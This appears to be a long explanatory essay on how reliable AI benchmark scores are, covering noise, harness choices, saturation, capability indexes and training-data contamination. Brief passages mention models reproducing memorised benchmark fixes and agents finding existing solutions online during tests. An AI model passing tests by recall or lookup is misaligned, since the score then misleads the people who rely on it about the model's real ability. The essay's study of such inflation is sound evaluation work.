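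Luck also affects scores because a model can answer the same item differently on different runs. The standard errors for A and B already include this variation, because each model's single set of answers reflects it. A tester can reduce it by running each item several times and averaging. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 items (the size of GPQA Diamond), going from one run to ten lowers the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further runs help less and less, because they don't change which items are on the test. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove this variation, since that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between items.

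Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, using 60,000 attempts by three models. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

Such noise can also inflate a score if a company reports its best run. Suppose a model is equally good at six effort settings, and chance alone gives the score from each run a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the six scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra gives the highest score across effort settings. Much of the difference between settings is real, but the reported scores are probably still somewhat too high.

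Published standard errors may leave out part of this uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Messing found that standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error of 1.3 points for A and B were 50% too small, the true figure would be 2.6 points.

### Errors that more items don't remove

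With a million items, the standard error would almost vanish. But if 3% of the answer key is wrong, 30,000 items will still be marked incorrectly, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the key will gain points over one that doesn't. Adding items also won't remove the gap that results when a grader rejects one model's correct answers slightly more often, perhaps because of their formatting.

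These faults can be common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates from an audit of SWE-bench Pro that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If no model could solve the broken tasks, a 2-point lead on the sound ones would shrink to 1.4 points overall. Broken tasks that a model can pass by a lucky guess about what the hidden tests require can also put the wrong model ahead.

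Some scores come from an incomplete run of a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, because of technical trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

The computer an agent works on can change its score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allowance, and the loosest had no limit. The model's success rate was 6 points higher under the loosest setting than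 under the strictest.

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended allowance mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change by more than chance could explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the model began to solve tasks it couldn't have solved with less. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any code, while a model that programs the mathematics from scratch can finish, so the limit partly determines which model scores higher.

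The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that leads of less than 3 points on such tests deserve scepticism unless the models ran under documented and matching conditions. This seems reasonable, although most of the evidence comes from Claude models. If every model ran on the same equipment, part of the error would cancel out, but release tables often combine a company's own test results with rivals' scores from public leaderboards.

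Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, shows that the scores in such tables can change within hours. She compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement, published on 3 September. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% about three hours later and 83% by the next day. OpenAI told Forlini that most of its tests have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's documentation for its own hallucination test doesn't give the number of items. Outsiders need that number to calculate a standard error.

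### The same model at 70% and 100%

The choice of harness can have a far larger effect. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The harness also changes which model leads. Claude Fable 5.2 was almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, according to Faisal, but the results list on ARC Prize's website has GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Fable at 97.72%. The list doesn't name the harness, but these figures can't come from the standard one.

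The adapter raises the model's score without relying on more computing time. In ARC Prize's September tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the best run with the adapter scored 99.9% and cost $18,817, while the best standard run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. The model still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". On the standard harness, leaving information out of its notes lowers the model's score.

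Some news reports compared scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, which had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra got 62.7%. The improvement was still large, but about 40% of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness is fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argues that every benchmark measures a model together with the technology around it, and that the standard harness throws away Sol's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replies that scores are comparable only if no company gets special settings. Both are right, but the scores they favor have different uses. The adapter score is more useful to a programmer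 who will use OpenAI's memory features, because it describes the system they will have. The standard score is better for comparing models under one set of rules, although it also rewards skill at taking notes. Comparing one company's adapter score with another's standard score is not useful for either purpose.

### Would a user notice?

Suppose A's 2-point lead over B is real, and the models disagree as often on a user's tasks as they did on the test. A would then make, on average, one fewer error in every 50 tasks. After 20 tasks, A would be ahead 45% of the time, tied 33% and behind 22%. Few people would notice such a difference, especially if they used only one of the models.

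Users may notice things that the score leaves out. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were level on Artificial Analysis' index when Fable ran at its xhigh setting, yet Mowshowitz reports that most of the feedback on Astra was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

The harm an error does also depends on whether the user catches it in time. For example, two models might each complete 100 tasks. Model A makes 8 errors and flags none of them. Model B makes 10 errors but flags 8 of them as doubtful, along with 12 correct answers. A missed error takes 60 minutes to fix later, and a flagged answer takes 5 minutes to check and, if necessary, correct.

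| | Model A | Model B | Model B if it flagged 20 answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors the user misses | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Answers the user checks | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of missed errors | 480 minutes | 120 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Cost of checking | 0 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Total cost | 480 minutes | 220 minutes | 580 minutes |

B is 2 points less accurate but takes less than half as much time. Checking all of A's answers wouldn't help, because 100 checks would take 500 minutes. The last column shows that B's advantage comes entirely from flagging the right answers to check, which depends on how well its confidence separates its errors from correct answers.

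The result also depends on how long a missed error takes to fix. If it took less than about 17 minutes, A would take less time overall. Someone asking for film recommendations has little reason to care about flags, but an accountant preparing tax returns has good reason to.

### When small leads matter

A 2-point lead can still be worth having. A company that handles a million requests a day would avoid 20,000 daily errors by choosing the better model. Small differences also compound when an agent completes many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. At 98% per step, the task's success rate falls to about 36%.

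A small lead is also more credible when it recurs. If A beat B by 2 points on each of ten independent tests like the one above, the standard error of the average gap would be 0.4 points, and the 95% interval would run from 1.2 to 2.8. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias that all ten tests shared, such as a harness that favored A. Ten wins in a company's own announcement are weaker evidence than ten wins on tests that someone chose before seeing the results. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI selected its GPT-6.2 launch graphs partly to look good.

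A small lead can be valuable for these reasons, but only if it is real. The company with a million daily requests doesn't need to rely on a leaderboard, because it can send a few thousand of its own requests to both models and measure the gap directly.

### Running a small blind comparison

Someone with far fewer tasks can also compare two models on their own work:

1. Collect recent tasks without picking the interesting ones, and keep the original wording of the requests. Decide how many to use before starting, because stopping as soon as one model is ahead produces false winners.
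2. Write down what a good result for each task would have to contain.
3. Give each task to both models in a new conversation, through the product and settings intended for everyday use.
4. Have a colleague or a short program remove the models' names and put each pair of answers in random order.
5. For each pair, record which answer is better or call it a tie, and note how many minutes each answer would take to check and fix.
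6. Reveal the names only after judging every pair.

For agents, the judge should examine the result of the work rather than the model's description of it. Anthropic gives the example of an AI travel agent that reports booking a flight. The judge should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

The analysis can ignore ties and treat the other pairs like coin tosses. The number of pairs a user needs depends on how often the better model really wins:

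| Share of non-tied pairs that the better model would win in the long run | Non-tied pairs needed for about 80% power | Wins needed to reject a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 15 |
| 70% | 50 | 33 |
| 60% | 200 | 115 |
| 55% | 800 | 429 |

If half the pairs are ties, the user needs twice as many tasks. Comparing 20 to 50 pairs in an afternoon can therefore reveal a strong preference but not a slight one. A result of 27 wins to 23 doesn't prove that the models are equally good, since one might still win about two thirds of the time in the long run. But it gives the user little reason to pay more for either model. The minutes recorded for checking and fixing may still show a difference.

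## What happens when the best models all score near the top?

On some tests, the leading models score so close to the maximum that no model can lead by much. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond in September 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%, a gap of one or two questions out of 198. A model with a perfect score would beat Astra by only eight questions.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the best models are tied well below the ceiling. In the paper's data, the top five models on LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, were within 1.1 points of one another at about 79%. A better training method may separate the models again on a stagnant test, but on a saturated one the scores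 are already too close to the ceiling.

A benchmark can still separate models after they reach human level. When GPQA appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 38.8% on the Diamond questions, slightly more than the third that skilled people from other fields got right. The test continued to separate models for about two more years.

Companies use "saturate" more loosely. OpenAI wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 with a score of 98%. But Claude Fable 5.1 scored about ten points lower in OpenAI's own table, so the test still distinguished between the two models.

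### Why the real ceiling is below 100%

If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators reviewed part of MMLU, the older multiple-choice test that MMLU-Pro is based on. They labelled each faulty question by type of error and traced questions to their original sources where they could. They found enough faults to justify a corrected subset, but had little success repairing the faults automatically.

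In a newer audit, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for suspicious questions by giving 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong in 63 of 69 disputed cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. If those 63 were the only faults, a perfect model would score 98.8%. The real ceiling is probably lower, because this method misses errors in the key that the models also make. A model could score above the ceiling only by matching some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorised them.

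Faulty items matter more as models improve. A model that is right 80% of the time makes so many real mistakes that the 1.2% of items with faulty keys hardly change its score. For a model that is right 99% of the time, those items would account for more than half of its recorded errors.

On coding benchmarks, the usual fault is a hidden test that rejects a working patch. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. The second score would show how much of the gap to 100% a better model could still close. Outsiders often can't work this out themselves. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It rated one as verified and three as flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because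 they had published too little information.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues tried to count them. They started from the benchmarks in 61 model reports by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, added some from widely cited papers, and ended up with 60 text-only tests. For each test, they took the scores of the top five models and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the chance error in that gap:

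$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}} \qquad\qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the first and fifth scores, and *n*_eff is the effective number of items. The saturation index *S* is close to 1 when the gap between the two scores is small compared with the chance error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, including 14 that reached 0.9.

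An ordinary standard error uses the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root, *n*_eff, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't distort the comparison. A test with 400 items counts as if it had 20. If the top score on that test is 92% and the fifth is 90%, the standard error of the gap is 9.0 points and the index is 0.95, which is very high. If all 400 items were counted, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the index would be 0.38, which is only moderate.

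The choice matters just as much for real benchmarks. The last column below gives the index with every item counted, calculated from the study's figures:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index as published | Index with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Under 0.01 |
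| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Under 0.01 |

The published version of the index treats models as tied too readily. On a 400-item test where the top model scores 92% and the fifth scores 87%, the index is 0.77, although an ordinary significance test would separate the two. Counting every item while keeping the same labels causes the opposite error. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, chance alone would put first and fifth place about 1.6 standard errors apart on average. The index would then be about 0.07, so a perfect tie would typically be labeled low saturation.

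Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices affected the results. When they counted every item, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. Their data are therefore decent evidence about which tests have lost more resolution than others, but only weakly support the claim that nearly half of all tests are saturated.

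The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so LiveBench at 79% looks even more saturated than MATH-500 at 99%. By the study's own definition, some of the 29 benchmarks are probably stagnant rather than saturated. On GPQA Diamond, the top five scores in the study ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index above 0.8, but the best score has since risen by eight points.

### What makes a test wear out?

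When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the benchmark properties together, age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The saturation index was higher for older tests and lower for tests with more items.

Neither result is as strong as it sounds. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index even when the scores are identical. (Larger tests are still better at detecting small differences.)

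The study's most surprising claim is that keeping a test private doesn't protect it from saturation. It found no significant difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the rest, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated, so even that result would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. Privacy may well fail to prevent saturation, since scores also rise as models become more capable, but four benchmarks are too few to tell.

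Multiple-choice tests did not saturate noticeably faster than tests with free-form answers. English-only tests appeared more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Tests written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of a test that had lasted, but that example no longer holds.

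They also recommend refreshing a test's items regularly. This makes memorised answers less useful, but LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new questions and still have a high index. New items of the same difficulty don't give strong models more room to improve their scores.

### The replacement cycle

Chollet and colleagues, who created ARC-AGI-2, reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. Scores rose faster on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Leading models scored under 1% in March 2026, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% on the standard harness. The leaders were already close to 100% with the more generous harness, so the same games can remain useful under one set of rules after they are saturated under another.

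SWE-bench Verified lasted a year and a half. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, as Ganhotra recounts.

Combined indexes have to replace tests that no longer separate the best models. In early September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* used version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which still included GPQA Diamond among its nine tests. Version 4.3 followed within days, dropping GPQA Diamond and moving to a later version of Terminal-Bench. Such a revision can change the score of a model that hasn't itself changed, so a reader comparing two scores needs to check that they come from the same version.

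New tests start out very hard. In November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, which covers fields such as chip design, finance and biology. The best model at the time scored 12%. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a test can also be too hard to rank models. When every model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the results gave almost no information about which was best.

### Mastery or lost resolution?

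Saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and covers a whole skill, a tie near the top means several models have learned that skill. Akhtar and colleagues contrast this with a test that is too small or shallow to show the remaining differences between models.

One way to tell the two apart is to make the task harder. In Epoch AI's SpireClimb, models play Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% and the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Scores at the basic level are close to saturated because the models can beat it, but someone who saw only those scores might think the models had mastered the game.

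New items of the same kind are another check, as when the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench exposed how little high IFEval scores had shown.

Small differences near the ceiling can also matter more than they appear to. A model that improves from 98% to 99% makes half as many errors. Detecting that improvement with 80% power would take about 2,300 items per model if the models were tested on different items, and nearly 800 at best if both answered the same ones. GPQA Diamond has only 198 items, and faulty items could easily be as common as the errors being measured.

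How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants help with school mathematics can treat a saturated test of the subject as a minimum requirement, then choose among the models that pass by price, speed or how well they explain things. A company that will run the same task a million times needs a larger or harder test.

### Putting all the models on one scale

One response is to join old and new tests into a single long scale, so that no one test has to last. This can be done when some models have taken both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this, developed with funding from Google DeepMind. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to current models.

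The method gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α. It then assumes that:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases beyond that point. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

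Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. A middle model scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. The middle model also scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2. A new model has taken only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts its capability 1 above the test's difficulty, at 3. The old and new models have no test in common, but because the middle model took both tests, we can place them on the same scale, 3 units apart.

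The same equation shows how saturation shrinks the differences between models' scores. Models with capabilities of 4 and 5 would score 98.2% and 99.3% on the easy test, but 88% and 95% on the hard one. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to the benchmarks that provide the most information about a model.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 2-point lead corresponds to less than two months of progress.

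The scale is better for comparing models across years than for choosing between today's leaders. It can't separate models that are tied on every test, so it still needs some benchmarks on which the leaders don't yet score near the top. Those are usually new and have few high scores, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

Epoch AI also recalculates all the scores together whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change without any new test of that model. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart put them at 169 and 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 also at 169 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 168. Astra's 3-point rise was larger than its original lead over Fable. The statistical uncertainty is similar in size. For o3, an older model with many results, the 90% interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

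Several assumptions could bias the scores:

- The basic equation runs from 0% to 100%, but faulty items lower the top of the range and lucky guesses raise the bottom.
- Many scores come from outside sources that tested different models under different harnesses.
- Companies choose which results to publish and may train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the first problem, but it can't remove the second.
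- The method uses each benchmark's average score and not the individual items. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its influence would roughly double.

The largest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability, much like the single general factor in studies of human intelligence. This works fairly well, since the equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite a related analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found a second pattern in the scores after general capability. Burnham called it "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding and weakness in vision and mathematics.

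Two models can therefore tie on the index while being good at different things. Suppose one scores 88% on a coding test and 50% on a mathematics test, and another does the reverse. A programmer would clearly prefer the first model, and a mathematician the second. But if the tests have the same slope and a difficulty of 0, the best fit gives both models a capability of 0.8. It predicts 69% for both on each test, so all four predictions are off by 19 points.

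Epoch AI publishes separate scores for some domains partly for this reason. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record and 4 points above its general score. To get a domain score, a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain, because results outside that range are too noisy.

Domain scores can't distinguish models by qualities that none of the benchmarks measure. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied at the top of the general index, yet Hong found Fable clearly better on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

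## How much of a score comes from having seen the test?

Scores can also approach the maximum because the questions were in the models' training data. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. A model can answer 624 either by working it out or by reproducing a solution from a website in its training data, and checking only the answer doesn't show which it did.

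Contamination is exposure to test items, or close copies of them, before or during the test. It accounts for most of the ways in which a score can outrun ability:

| Route | Example | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact items in the training data | A website lists James's problem with the answer | An accident, unless someone included it on purpose |
| Reworded or translated items in the training data | A French worksheet has Jacques write the same letters | Usually an accident, and hard to prevent |
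| Practice on near-identical material | A company generates a million problems in GSM8K's style | Ordinary study if the skill carries over to other problems, otherwise teaching to the test |
| Looking up the answer during the test | An agent finds the solution online | Cheating if the rules forbid it, otherwise a fault in the harness |
| Publishing the best of many private versions | A company tests 27 versions of a model and releases one | Selective reporting, which needs no leak |

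Companies can easily train on test questions by accident because they train on much of the public web. Ai2 publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that this data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported Olmo's score. Ai2 has since fixed the error. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders couldn't find a similar mistake there.

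SWE-bench gives coding agents an unusual opportunity to look up answers, because it uses old versions of public projects whose later history contains the real fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch blocks internet access during the test and deletes all history after the date of the bug report. Finding an existing fix might be useful to a programmer, but a score earned that way is weak evidence that an agent can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet.

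### How a small leak changes a ranking

Suppose a test has 500 items. On items that neither model has seen, model A gets 80% right and model B gets 78%. But B's training data included 60 of the items with their answers. If *c* is the share of leaked items, *p* is B's accuracy on unseen items and *r* is its accuracy on leaked ones, then:

$$\text{score} = (1 - c)\,p + c\,r$$

With *c* at 0.12 and perfect recall, B scores 80.6% and overtakes A. The leak adds only about 13 correct answers, because B would have got about 47 of the 60 leaked items right anyway.

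A smaller leak could also put B ahead. B trails by 10 items, so 11 leaked items would be enough if B would otherwise have missed them all. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 items, five would be enough for the same percentage gap. If A had seen the same 60 items as B, it would have scored 82.4% and kept its lead. Contamination therefore distorts a ranking most when the models have seen different amounts of the test.

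### Searching for the test in the training data

The simplest check is to search the training data for long strings of words that also appear in test items. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words. This method misses problems that have been reworded or translated.

To see how much such filters miss, Spiesberger and colleagues converted test items and a large sample of Olmo's training data into vectors and collected the closest matches. They then used a Gemini model to judge which matches posed essentially the same task. Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of a set of competition programming problems from the website CodeForces. None of the filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

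The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One of its items asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise for Python learners. But the same problem affects other subjects. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool that also matches similar words, lists 36 benchmark items that only this looser search flagged, including one about the difference between direct and alternating current. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing every copy of a question still leaves other traces, such as forum discussions and fragments of solutions.

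### Checking for unusually probable wording

Testers who can't see the training data can check whether a model assigns an unusually high probability to the wording of the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, calculated this for the GSM8K items:

$$\frac{1}{c} \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the next token, *x*₍<ᵢ₎ is the text before it, and *c* is the number of characters in the item. A higher value means the model could predict the wording more easily.

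Models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K test items tended to have more inflated scores, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the most inflated scores assigned the items fairly low probabilities, possibly because it had trained on similar reasoning without seeing the questions. The Llemma models assigned the test high probabilities, and their public training data contained a few GSM8K items, but their scores were hardly inflated. High probabilities can therefore suggest that a model has seen a text but can't show that this raised its score. Many commercial services also don't reveal the necessary probabilities.

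### Writing a twin of the test

A more direct method is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores drop. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K by having people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with similar numbers of steps and similar-sized answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems or 4.4 of the new ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

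Some 2024 models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had learned to solve such problems even if they had also seen the test. Their evidence is that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the data for that model alone.

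A twin test can't detect practice that helps equally on both versions. If the new problems are slightly harder, the drop in scores looks like contamination.

### Changing names, numbers and dates

Altering existing problems takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turns GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, so the problem about James could instead be about Sofia writing five-page letters. A drop in accuracy suggests that a model relied partly on having seen the original version, although awkward numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. A model that has memorised the method for this problem would still pass. Zhang and colleagues note that such variations cover only a tiny part of the problems someone could write.

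Changing a condition in the problem is a tougher check, because the memorised method then gives the wrong answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to familiar Chinese problems and found that leading models of the time could lose more than half their performance. The drop shows that the models relied too heavily on familiar patterns, but it doesn't necessarily show contamination. A model might also mistake an odd condition in a famous puzzle for a typo.

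Testers can also compare a model's accuracy on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) makes this possible by regularly adding new problems. If accuracy drops sharply at the cutoff, the model had probably seen some of the older items. But the newer problems may be harder, and a new problem can closely resemble a much older one.

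### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, had some unclear bug reports and some hidden tests that rejected correct fixes. To address these problems, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one. In August 2024, it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

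They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests checked for details that a correct fix didn't need. One test checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI also found that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible with only the information given. On one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django, a popular web framework, had introduced the option the hidden tests required.

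To search for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a bug report and its fix from the task's ID alone. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have hinted at them, a second model checked the strongest cases for such hints.

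In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because its audit had found broken tasks.

Scores on the older test also kept rising. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 first in September with 97.0%. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks but solved every other one would score 83.6%. If Vals AI used the same tasks as OpenAI, Opus must have solved at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have memorized the fixes, but it may also have guessed what the project's maintainers would want, as a strong programmer sometimes can. The benchmark's developers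 have also repaired some problems over time.

By autumn 2026, Epoch AI had labelled the benchmark "flawed". It had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors, but OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16.4% of the full set. OpenAI examined only the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the true share could be higher.

### How much of the coding score was recall?

OpenAI showed that models remembered some solutions, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) comes closer to an estimate. It gave ten models only a bug report and the name of the project, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 59% for mostly newer bugs from the same projects and 55% for bugs from other popular projects.

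Some bug reports mention the file's path, which reveals the answer. When Liang and colleagues excluded those reports, o3 scored 70%, 50% and 47%, so the gap remained. In another test, the models saw the code just before a fix and had to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one edited passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. An exact match is strong evidence of memory when the passage is long, but a one-line fix may match because it is the obvious thing to write.

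None of these tests shows how much recall raises the benchmark score. To estimate this, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised the projects while keeping the bugs the same. The researchers reworded the reports, changed the names of files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop was for a Gemini model tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

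Rewording the bug reports made almost no difference, but changing the names alone lowered the scores of the three models tested this way by 6.0 to 7.4 points. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) found a similar effect in a smaller model, whose success at finding the right file fell from 62.3% to 42.0% when the file paths were renamed.

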